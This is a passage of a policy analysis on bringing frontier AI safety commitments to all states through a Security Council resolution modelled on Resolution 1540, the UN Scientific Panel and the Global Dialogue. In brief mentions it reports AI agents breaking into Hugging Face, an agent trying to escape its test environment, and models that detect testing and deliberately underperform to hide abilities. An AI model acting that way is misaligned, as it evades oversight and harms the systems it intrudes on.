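A UN sponsor could offer states assured access to computing power if they register their clusters and stop smuggling, a bargain closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's. BIS already makes part of this exchange when it considers a licence for Malaysia or Brazil, since it weighs how well that country enforces export controls and cooperates with American officials. But the applicant has no say in the standard and no right to the chips if its country meets it. A universal agreement would have to provide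 both, and the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to refuse licences.

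## A Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540

The Security Council could impose duties on every state without offering each government something in return. It did so for weapons of mass destruction on 28 April 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The Council usually responds to particular wars or crises and rarely makes general rules, so anyone drafting a binding UN text on frontier AI would probably start from Resolution 1540.

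### What a drafter would copy

The United States wanted to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and from traffickers such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network sold nuclear technology abroad. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the resolution to a speech by President George W. Bush in 2003. The United States circulated a draft that December, and the five permanent members debated it for months before bringing in the ten elected members. China got the United States to remove a clause on stopping ships at sea.

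The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text. In the preamble, the Council affirms that the spread of these weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security", which is the finding it needs to use its Chapter VII powers. It then decides that all states shall:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to make, acquire or use the weapons;
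- adopt and enforce "appropriate effective" laws against these activities, including attempts, assistance and financing;
- set up domestic controls over related materials, which means keeping account of them, guarding them, policing borders and controlling exports.

The word "appropriate" lets each government choose its own laws, much as a duty of due diligence would. A country with no nuclear industry needs less extensive laws than France does.

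The Council also created a committee of its fifteen members to receive national reports. The committee does not investigate breaches or impose sanctions. Its first mandate lasted two years, and the Council has renewed it several times, most recently until November 2032. The first reports were due within six months, but about a third of UN members had still sent nothing after two years. More than 180 states have now reported at least once. Many governments needed help with the work, and the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study with lessons for cyberspace, emphasises coordination, capacity-building and risk assessment.

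### Where the model fits frontier AI and where it breaks

| Part of Resolution 1540 | Equivalent for frontier AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of a threat to peace | A finding about misuse of frontier models, or about their development in general | Good for biological weapons, disputed for AI development |
| No support for non-state actors | No support for groups that seek weapons through AI | Good for terrorists, but governments openly fund and hire AI developers |
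| "Appropriate effective" laws | Criminal laws against deliberate misuse, or a licensing law | Good for deliberate acts, poor for accidents |
| Controls on materials and exports | Security for model weights and limits on transferring them | Works until someone copies or publishes the weights |
| National control lists | A list of dangerous capabilities, or a limit on computing power | Poor, because any list soon goes out of date |
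| Committee and national reports | Reports on national laws, or on each licensed model | Easy to copy, but only as useful as what states disclose |

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities concerned. No government lawfully authorizes a private biological weapon, so terrorists and traffickers fit the definition. Frontier developers are lawful companies, and their governments want them to succeed. To bring them under a similar resolution, the Council would first have to outlaw something they now do legally, such as training a large model without a licence.

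Criminal law is also written for people who mean to do wrong. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have ordered its agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a law against helping terrorists would not have covered the incident. Governments can reduce such accidents by requiring tests and secure facilities, as they do for reactors and aircraft. But this is safety regulation of lawful businesses, which the Council attempted in 2004 only where dangerous weapons materials were involved.

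Control lists would also be harder to keep current for AI than for nuclear materials. Enriched uranium stays equally dangerous from year to year, so officials can leave it on a list, but a model that nobody could have built in January may be ordinary by December. A limit on computing power would become outdated too. If the computing power needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 3²), which is below a limit fixed at 10²⁶.

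Copied model weights are harder to deal with than stolen nuclear material. A laboratory that counts its plutonium can discover that some is missing, and police may recover it. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows no loss, and a government that finds one copy cannot know whether others exist. Controls therefore have to work before the first leak or publication. But they can also hinder defenders, as the July attack showed. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools were more restricted. A strict ban on transferring capable models might have removed that option.

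### The Council's first debates on AI

Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. China warned against letting AI become a "runaway horse", while the American delegate objected to governments that use it for censorship and repression, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) notes that the United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it.

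South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a larger debate on 24 September 2025. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Guterres renewed his call there for a treaty against weapons that kill without human control. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralized international control of AI. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security, supported by France, Denmark and Greece. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* says the statement acknowledged significant risks from irresponsible use. Only four of the Council's fifteen members joined it, and Slovenia's term ended that day.

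### What the Council heard on 23 September 2026

The Council's next meeting was its first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the meeting because of that summer's incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Barrot (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, argued that models which can act outside the limits their designers set are a real threat, and that governments would be naive to think they knew of every incident.

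ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026) lists the four questions for the meeting: what the risks to peace are, how states and others could respond, which diplomatic and confidence-building measures might help, and how to evaluate and verify models as quickly as companies develop them. None was directly about whether the Council should impose binding rules.

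Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the request closest to Resolution 1540. According to dpa-AFX (2026), he suggested "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology and for common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) adds that he wanted international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents.

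Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, wanted much more. According to *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the members that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. He said developers should have to convince independent experts that a model is safe before training it and again before deploying it. He asked for licences and compulsory liability insurance, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. He rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying that their own choices had created the race.

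Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. But he thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, including between a few countries and the rest of the world. He defended open-source models as part of the solution and criticized "fear-based narratives". His evidence supports rules on disclosure and counts against rules that would reserve capable models for a few licensed companies.

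Sam Altman of OpenAI was the least specific. He said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes him as saying that competing countries had come together over powerful technologies before and should do so again. A drafter could cite his remarks to support cooperation, but hardly to support any particular clause.

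The permanent members then gave five different answers.

**France** proposed the largest role for the UN. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Barrot urged states to write rules together within the UN framework, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. He compared the moment to the early days of nuclear technology.

The United Kingdom agreed that governments could not leave safety to companies. Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'* reported that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted common global standards but intended to pursue them through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He did not propose a Council resolution.

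The United States rejected global regulation. According to dpa-AFX, Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures". He thought the Council should share best practices so that governments could build their own expertise.

**China** called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said technology giants should submit to regulation by law and oversight by the public. He also accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their lead through monopoly, and said countries should be free to choose whose technology they use.

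Russia put human control first but wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Xinhua reported that Russia's deputy ambassador also insisted on a consensus-based dialogue among governments, which would give only a small role to the companies that had just spoken.

The meeting ended without an international agreement, as RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* noted. Journalists did not report any of the five responding directly to Amodei's proposal to ban making biological weapons with AI. Most of the disagreement was about who should govern AI in general, a question a narrow resolution could largely avoid.

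The Council returned to technology on 24 November, when Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired an open debate on conflict resolution. Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), but speakers mainly discussed war, disinformation and peacekeeping. SGGP's *Vietnam ready to join UN states in responsible use of emerging technologies* (2026) reported broad concern about misuse and support for human oversight.

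India's statement is the most useful to a drafter, although India was not a Council member. Its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, called the potential misuse of AI by terrorists and non-state actors "a matter of grave concern" (ETV Bharat, *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts*, 2026). In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's Malayalam edition, he also objected to export controls and licensing regimes that deny technology to others. India might therefore accept the criminal law provisions of a new Resolution 1540 but oppose its export controls.

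Council members can also test a draft resolution in a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security before tabling it. The group first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

### Two drafts

Amodei's ban and Bengio's licences suggest two resolutions. Both drafts below are hypothetical outlines under Chapter VII. The narrow one would follow Resolution 1540 closely:

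> *Determining* that the use of artificial intelligence by non-State actors to make biological weapons constitutes a threat to international peace and security,
>
> 1. *Decides* that all States shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws which prohibit any non-State actor from using artificial intelligence to make or acquire biological weapons, or from knowingly helping another to do so;
>
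> 2. *Decides* that all States shall take effective measures to prevent such use, including tests of the most capable models before release and checks on orders for synthetic DNA;
>
> 3. *Calls upon* all States to report on these measures within one year to the Committee established under resolution 1540 (2004);

The broad one would keep the legal form of Resolution 1540 but change who has to comply:

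> *Determining* that the development of the most capable artificial intelligence models without adequate safeguards constitutes a threat to international peace and security,
>
> 1. *Decides* that all States shall prohibit the training of any model above the limit in the annex without a licence from a national authority;
>
> 2. *Decides* that no State shall grant a licence until independent experts have found the model safe to train, or permit its release until they have found it safe to deploy;
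>
> 3. *Decides* that all States shall require licence holders to secure model weights and report serious incidents;
>
> 4. *Decides* to establish a Committee to receive reports on every licence and to revise the annex at least every six months;

| Property | Narrow draft | Broad draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | All 193 states, with some work for each of them | All 193 states, but nearly all the work falls on a few hosts of developers |
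| Precision | High for the crime, low for "effective measures" | High for the training limit, low for "safe" |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding |
| Monitoring | National reports to an existing committee | Reports on each licence to a new committee |
| Ease of revision | Rarely needed for the crime itself | Needed constantly, with the consent of whoever sits on the committee |

The narrow draft would not address the incidents that led France to call the September meeting, because they involved loss of control and no biological weapon. The broad draft could address them, since a licensing authority could have asked how OpenAI isolated its agents before the tests began. The main difficulty with the broad draft is in its second paragraph, because researchers do not yet agree on what would show that an untrained model is safe. An honest regulator might therefore have to refuse every application,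 and a lenient one could approve them all.

The broad draft's committee would also work badly if it copied the 1540 Committee's membership and its practice of deciding by consensus. Any of the fifteen members could then block a revision of the annex, and a permanent member whose companies were about to cross the limit would have a strong reason to.

### What the narrow draft would add

States already have most of the duties in the narrow draft. Resolution 1540 requires them to outlaw the making of biological weapons by non-state actors, whatever tools those actors use, including AI. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which nearly every state has joined, also obliges its parties to prohibit and prevent such weapons in their territory. A paragraph that only added the words "using artificial intelligence" would change very little, except in a country whose courts read an old law narrowly.

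The two papers that address the subject most directly start from Resolution 1540. Punzi's *New technologies and AI* (2024) considers how the resolution might develop as militaries adopt AI. Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* is more critical and argues that the resolution does not account for intangible AI technologies with both civilian and military uses. This fairly describes what states now control, but somewhat overstates the gap in the resolution's text. The Council's definition of related materials includes "technology" on national control lists, so a state can already list model weights if it thinks they could help someone design a weapon, though it does not have to. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, for example, would have controlled exports of some advanced weights.

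The narrow draft's main addition to existing laws would therefore be its second paragraph. A company that publishes a model without testing it usually does not intend to help a terrorist, so it would not be guilty as an accomplice under those laws, but a duty to test would apply to it. A duty to check DNA orders would catch some would-be attackers when they tried to buy the DNA they needed, even if they had used a downloaded model that no one could recall. It would also work however quickly AI improved.

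Some of this could happen without a new resolution. The Council has already told states to take rapid advances in science and technology into account when they carry out Resolution 1540, most recently when it renewed the committee in 2022. The committee, which is due to complete a review before December 2027, could add questions on model testing and DNA orders to its reporting template, and governments would have to consider how to answer. These questions would create no new legal duty, but Council members might agree to them more readily than to another Chapter VII resolution.

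### Should the Council legislate for all states?

India made the best-known objection to Resolution 1540 before the vote in 2004, criticizing the Council's growing tendency to make laws for the whole international community. Pakistan, then an elected member, also doubted that fifteen states should legislate for everyone, but voted for the text after its sponsors revised it. According to this objection, the UN's founders gave the Council emergency powers over particular threats, and general rules should come from treaties that each state can accept or refuse. The five permanent members can also veto any measure to enforce the rules against themselves.

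Defenders of the resolution reasonably reply that the Charter does not require a threat to come from one country or a measure to be temporary, and that most governments have since sent reports to the committee and accepted its renewals. Legislating through the Council is also faster than negotiating a treaty. But legal authority does not make officials willing to act, and a government that sees a duty as somebody else's project can satisfy the committee with a thin report.

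The objection is much weaker against the narrow draft than against the broad one. Nearly all states have agreed by treaty that nobody may make biological weapons, so the Council would add detail to a rule they chose for themselves. No comparable treaty restricts the training of AI models, so under the broad draft the Council would both write the first rule and enforce it, and the members with vetoes would include the United States and China. Governments that hope to build their own models could easily see the licences as a way to keep them out. Fu Cong's complaint that AI should not become a game for rich countries would apply to such a regime, even though China would be among its main beneficiaries.

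An expiry date would meet part of this objection. The Council could adopt a licensing rule for three years, for example, while states negotiated a treaty. If the rule had no expiry date, one permanent member could keep it in force after it became outdated by vetoing its repeal. The Council's members would have to defend a temporary rule again to renew it, although a single veto could block the renewal.

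### Nine votes and no veto

The narrow draft could probably win the nine votes it needs, but it is less certain to avoid a veto. France and the United Kingdom would probably support it, and most elected members would have little reason to oppose a measure against biological terrorism. An exact count would be premature because five of the ten elected seats change hands on 1 January 2027.

The United States wrote Resolution 1540, and a duty that each state carries out through its own laws fits Kratsios's preference for domestic capacity. In September 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could help. But the American government has so far kept pre-release testing voluntary. A sponsor who wanted Washington's vote would probably have to drop the testing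 duty, which is half of what the draft would add, but might be able to keep the check on DNA orders.

China would check the draft for anything that resembled an export control. It accepted Resolution 1540 once the United States had removed the clause it disliked most, and it might do the same here or abstain. The 1540 model suits Russia's demand for national controls, but Russia does not always vote for rules it agrees with. In April 2024 it vetoed an American and Japanese draft resolution on weapons of mass destruction in space, although the draft's main obligation was already in a treaty that Russia had joined. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia has also accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. It failed to win a Council investigation in 2022 and could reopen the dispute in any negotiation on biological weapons.

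Agreeing on even non-binding language about technology can take the Council some effort. According to Global Issues, members were due in September 2026 to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over its references to particular groups and its new language on technology. Presidential statements need the agreement of all fifteen members, so one or two of them may have caused the difficulty.

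There is perhaps a one in four chance that the Council will adopt a narrow, binding resolution by the end of 2028. Most of that chance depends on a sponsor accepting a resolution limited to criminal law and checks on DNA orders. A biological attack or a near miss involving AI would sharply raise the chance of adoption.

The broad draft has almost no chance while the present US administration is in office. Speaking in the Council, Kratsios rejected new global governance structures, and the June 2026 executive order rules out mandatory licensing in the United States. A Russian veto is also likely, because the independent experts in the second paragraph would constrain decisions Moscow wants to make nationally. Nine votes would be possible but hard to find. If France, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Greece and Latvia had all supported the draft in 2026, the sponsor would still have needed four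 of the seven other elected members, and a US veto would have defeated it even with nine votes in favour.

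## Gradual uptake through the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Gradual uptake can spread a small group's practice without a vote on its text, whereas a binding Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto. It happens when a universal body keeps repeating the practice, comparing it with others and refining it until officials everywhere treat it as the common reference. Governments don't have to endorse the G7's wording or defend it at home, but they haven't promised to follow it either.

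Two United Nations bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, could gradually extend frontier AI commitments to all countries. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that with guidance from the two bodies "we can align our technical baselines", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI for humanity*. In July he told delegates in Geneva that when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

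### What the Assembly allows the two bodies to do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, gives the Panel a narrow task. The Panel reviews existing research and publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", along with thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. Its 40 members, whom the Assembly appointed by a vote in February 2026, serve for three years in a personal capacity.

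If research supports it, the Panel may report that outside testers find faults that developers miss, but it may not tell governments to require outside tests. Its task does not include testing models, so it depends on what companies, institutes and universities publish.

Governments do not approve the AI Panel's text, whereas the member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve the summary of each major report line by line. This process is slow and lets them soften the findings, but a government that has approved a sentence can hardly dispute it later. The AI Panel can publish faster and more bluntly, but any government can say that it never agreed to the findings.

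The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days and brings governments together with companies, scientists and civil society. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Delegations do not negotiate the summary, so they cannot block any sentence in it, but they have not agreed to its contents.

The Assembly requires states to agree on shared wording at only one step of this route. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. States could satisfy this requirement by listing topics without agreeing on any measures.

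Both bodies must also limit their work to non-military AI. Negotiators made this limit explicit in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The limit is hard to apply to frontier models because armies and hospitals can use the same model. A shared UN record of AI incidents created under this mandate would leave out an AI agent's failure on a military network, even if civilian users faced the same fault.

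### What the Panel found about testing and safeguards

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and some of its most critical findings are about testing. Frontier developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own models' safety, and government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel concluded that without the independent assessment that is normal for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety largely depends on "developer goodwill". It added that developers set their own thresholds for restricting a model, without standardized evaluation or outside verification. This is also the main weakness of the Seoul commitments.

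Better access would solve only part of the problem. Models may have memorized the answers to public tests, and they score almost perfectly on a growing number of them. Some models can tell when they are being tested and could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly. The Panel also found that safeguards against misuse are insufficient even for proprietary models, where developers have the most control.

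The Scientific Panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs to use biological and chemical weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Sponsors and opponents of Security Council action against AI-assisted biological weapons could each quote part of that finding to support their position.

The report also shows that gradual uptake is already happening. The Panel repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit and which Bengio also chairs. It relies on that source for its remark about developer goodwill and for its account of the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. These citations have brought an assessment that began with 28 countries and the European Union to the whole UN membership without a vote.

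The Scientific Panel went further than the Network on one point, the testing of whole AI systems. The Network's members had left open how to test a system, including its tools, instead of the model alone. The Panel wrote that evaluators must test the deployed system, with its tools, environment and users. It gave no method, but an official planning a new institute now has a UN source for the principle.

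### How far the Panel avoids recommendations

The co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented the report as a common baseline of evidence for all governments, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The Panel repeats that it does not prescribe policy.

Its members did not keep strictly to this. They wrote that companies need "legal incentives" to develop safer systems, and that incident-reporting rules must account for who controls an AI agent. They described a UN platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. These statements do not propose a particular law, but they go beyond summarizing research. A government that opposes regulation could fairly object to them, yet they are too general for a government that wants regulation to copy into a bill.

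The Scientific Panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company promises, and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. It listed the four AI summits, the Network, the standards bodies and others as places where governments and developers already talk, but called each "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The list includes the OECD's partnership on AI but not the Hiroshima process.

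The Panel plans a brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate them. This could be its most useful contribution to making commitments universal, because the brief could compare the small groups' practices without asking any government to approve one. But the brief may be limited by the evidence, which the Panel already calls "thin", since its members can only synthesize existing studies. The OECD's reporting framework, for example, has produced many descriptions of company procedures but few measurements of their results.

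### Grounds for doubting its independence

A government that dislikes a finding can question the Panel's independence on several grounds. Secretary-General Guterres recommended the list of members to the Assembly. In remarks published by the UN, he told the members that their assessments were independent even of the UN, then introduced his own technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as the coordinator of their secretariat. Guterres also campaigns openly for international rules on AI, which makes the arrangement at least awkward.

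The Panel's funding is another concern. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and invited states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. It requires donors' names to be public but does not bar AI developers from donating. Candidates for the Panel must disclose conflicts of interest, but a job at an AI company does not disqualify them.

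Bengio's advocacy may be the easiest thing for critics to attack. In September 2026 he told the Security Council that developers should need licences, two months after presenting a report that was meant to be non-prescriptive. He is free to speak for himself, but few delegates will separate his personal views from his work on the panel as carefully as the resolution does.

These are reasons to watch the Panel, but they are far from enough to show bias. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The members include people from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. The report represents "a broad consensus" among them, so a finding on testing would be hard to dismiss as the view of one bloc.

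### What the co-chairs recorded in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives attendance as more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.

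The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the passage:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Countries remain divided by their infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, so they need sustained investment and cooperation.
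- Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protect children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

The four areas do not mention the Hiroshima process, the Network or the companies' commitments, nor do they mention tests before release, serious incidents or loss of control. The co-chairs came closest to referring to the small groups when they called for "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives".

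Delegates had almost three hours to discuss safety, judging by the recording of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. But governments had ranked capacity-building first in the written consultations, while most other groups had put safety first, and the four areas are much closer to the governments' order. The four areas also omit a ban on AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, one of the red lines that civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

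Specialists agreed more on safety. At a meeting hosted by the Red Cross and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, researchers launched a study of eight jurisdictions: the United States, China, the European Union, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the areas of convergence included evaluation before deployment. So there is material for a stronger summary, at least among the states with the most AI development, but the 2027 co-chairs would have to bring it into the official sessions.

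### Incident reporting, from the OECD to the Assembly

Incident reporting probably has the best chance of any small-group practice of becoming universal through the Panel and the Dialogue. The Hiroshima Code includes it among the practices developers should work towards, and the OECD keeps a database of AI incidents. G7 leaders discussed incident sharing in June 2026, and France included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the talks, according to Tanner and colleagues. Amodei, Bengio and the 22 leaders who signed the September call have also asked for incident reporting.

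| Step | Date | What could happen | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD database | Already running | The OECD records incidents and sorts them by type | Companies keep failures private |
| Scientific Panel | First comprehensive report due in 2027, no date for the brief | The Panel compares the OECD's method with others | Members choose other subjects or find too little evidence |
| Global Dialogue | 3–4 May 2027, New York | Delegations discuss the comparison and the co-chairs record it | Two days and many competing topics |
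| Common understandings | In time for the Compact review | Governments name incident reporting as a priority | A large state refuses, or the text is only a list of topics |
| Review of the Global Digital Compact | Assembly session that opens in September 2027 | The Assembly asks an agency to run a shared system | The Assembly does not renew the Panel and the Dialogue |

The Scientific Panel has already taken part of the second step. Its July report mentions the OECD's database, a similar one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and an upcoming EU requirement that providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents. It notes that expanding such databases would follow established practice in other high-consequence industries.

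A brief would have to go further and compare definitions of an incident. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would count under almost any of them. An agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed would be a near miss, which a database that relies largely on press reports will seldom contain. If the Panel showed which events each definition includes and excludes, a regulator in Nairobi or Lima could choose between them without joining the OECD.

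The practice could also spread without reaching the last row of the table. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly encouraged UN agencies to take the work of the Panel and the Dialogue into account when they help countries build AI capacity. A UN trainer could give officials the OECD's categories as a template, which they could copy into a national form. If this happened in fifty countries, it would do more to make the practice universal than a sentence in a co-chairs' summary. But those governments would be using categories they had no vote on, and they already object to the small groups' commitments for that reason.

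If the Assembly adopted a text on incidents at the review, gradual uptake would have become restatement. Sponsors would again have to negotiate the exact wording, but they would start with a term that many officials already used.

The choice of co-chairs may help. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the President of the Assembly appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs in October 2026. South Korea hosted the Seoul summit and belongs to the Network, so its diplomats know the clubs' work on safety. The co-chairs will have little time, since the session that includes the review begins only about four months after the Dialogue.

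The mandate is uncertain. The Assembly decided to hold the Dialogue every year but named venues only for 2026 and 2027. It also said it "may" decide at the review whether the terms for both bodies continue. If states cannot agree on a renewal, supporters could argue that the annual Dialogue continues anyway, while opponents could argue that it no longer has a basis. The Panel's members would still have more than a year left to serve.

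### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

At a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked for faster action, giving member states a year to agree on a framework for managing AI's risks. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him calling for a "principles-based multilateral framework" that is open to every country and has credible, independent overseers. States could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

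Much of the proposal would draw on work the clubs have begun. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents and more capacity to test AI in local conditions. He accepted that one approach would not suit every country. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also asked for openness about near misses.

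A Secretary-General cannot make states negotiate by setting a deadline. The consultations on common understandings are the obvious place to start negotiations, but the Assembly designed them to choose priorities, not to draft a testing regime. The November 2027 deadline also falls early in the Assembly session that will review the Compact, and that session runs until September 2028. A framework finished by the deadline would probably be a short statement of principles.

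Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to press for it. He said he would advise his successor to make AI a priority, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, but as of 23 November the UN had not selected a successor. A new Secretary-General who needs American money and cooperation on other matters might let the deadline pass quietly.

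The response in Bridgetown was friendly but put more weight on development. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She reported that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of processors to give countries basic computing power. In the Bridgetown Call to Action, the summit urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. As at Geneva, participants combined the safety proposal with a request for resources, and a sponsor who ignored that request would probably lose the support of many of them.

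Head Topics, drawing on an AFP report, more bluntly called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. That is a reasonable view of a common testing regime with independent oversight, given what Kratsios had told the Security Council two months earlier, but it is too sweeping for a set of principles, since both countries have accepted principles before.

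### Does dialogue replace decision?

Critics of this route can argue that governments talk about AI to avoid making decisions. A minister can attend two days of meetings and speak in favour of safety without taking on any new duty. Meanwhile, the technology keeps advancing. The Scientific Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 4 to 11 in the 14 months between the Panel's report and the earliest possible date of the Compact review.

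Supporters reply that the talks build acceptance among governments that other forums leave out. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in major discussions on AI governance. If the 163 delegations in Geneva all came from UN members, at least 88 of those countries attended. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity when other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. Before the first session, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) argued that results would take at least two Dialogues, and that governments could use the time until May 2027 to "consolidate areas of convergence".

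There is little sign so far that the Dialogue has kept anyone from acting. Australia and the European Union took part in Geneva and joined the call for mandatory safety tests two months later. The United States rejects global rules for reasons unrelated to the Dialogue. No decision on licensing or a common testing regime was within reach, so the talks did not take the place of one.

The critics have a better case on incident reporting. States already support it in general terms in resolution 78/265, so another paragraph endorsing it would add almost nothing. They still lack a shared definition of a serious incident and a near miss. Governments could negotiate one in the Assembly now, using the OECD's work as a draft, and the Panel could help them improve it each year. If they leave it for the Compact review, they may wait until September 2028 for a definition that a small group of experts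 could draft in a few months.

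## China's objection to exclusive groupings and its position on each text

If the Assembly used the OECD's work as the starting point for negotiating a definition of a serious AI incident, China could object that a small group of mostly Western states had written the draft. Chinese officials have objected to AI rules on similar grounds for three years. They repeat the same few phrases, but with changes in wording that matter to a sponsor.

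### What Chinese officials have objected to

Xi Jinping announced China's main statement on AI governance, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), in October 2023, less than two weeks before the G7 released the Hiroshima Code. The initiative opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting AI supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Read literally, the first objection covers only groups that try to hold other countries back, so it applies to the chip coalitions but not to the Hiroshima Code.

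Within days, China's ambassador sent the Initiative to the United Nations Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The letter came under General Assembly agenda items that included development, information security and the Biological Weapons Convention.

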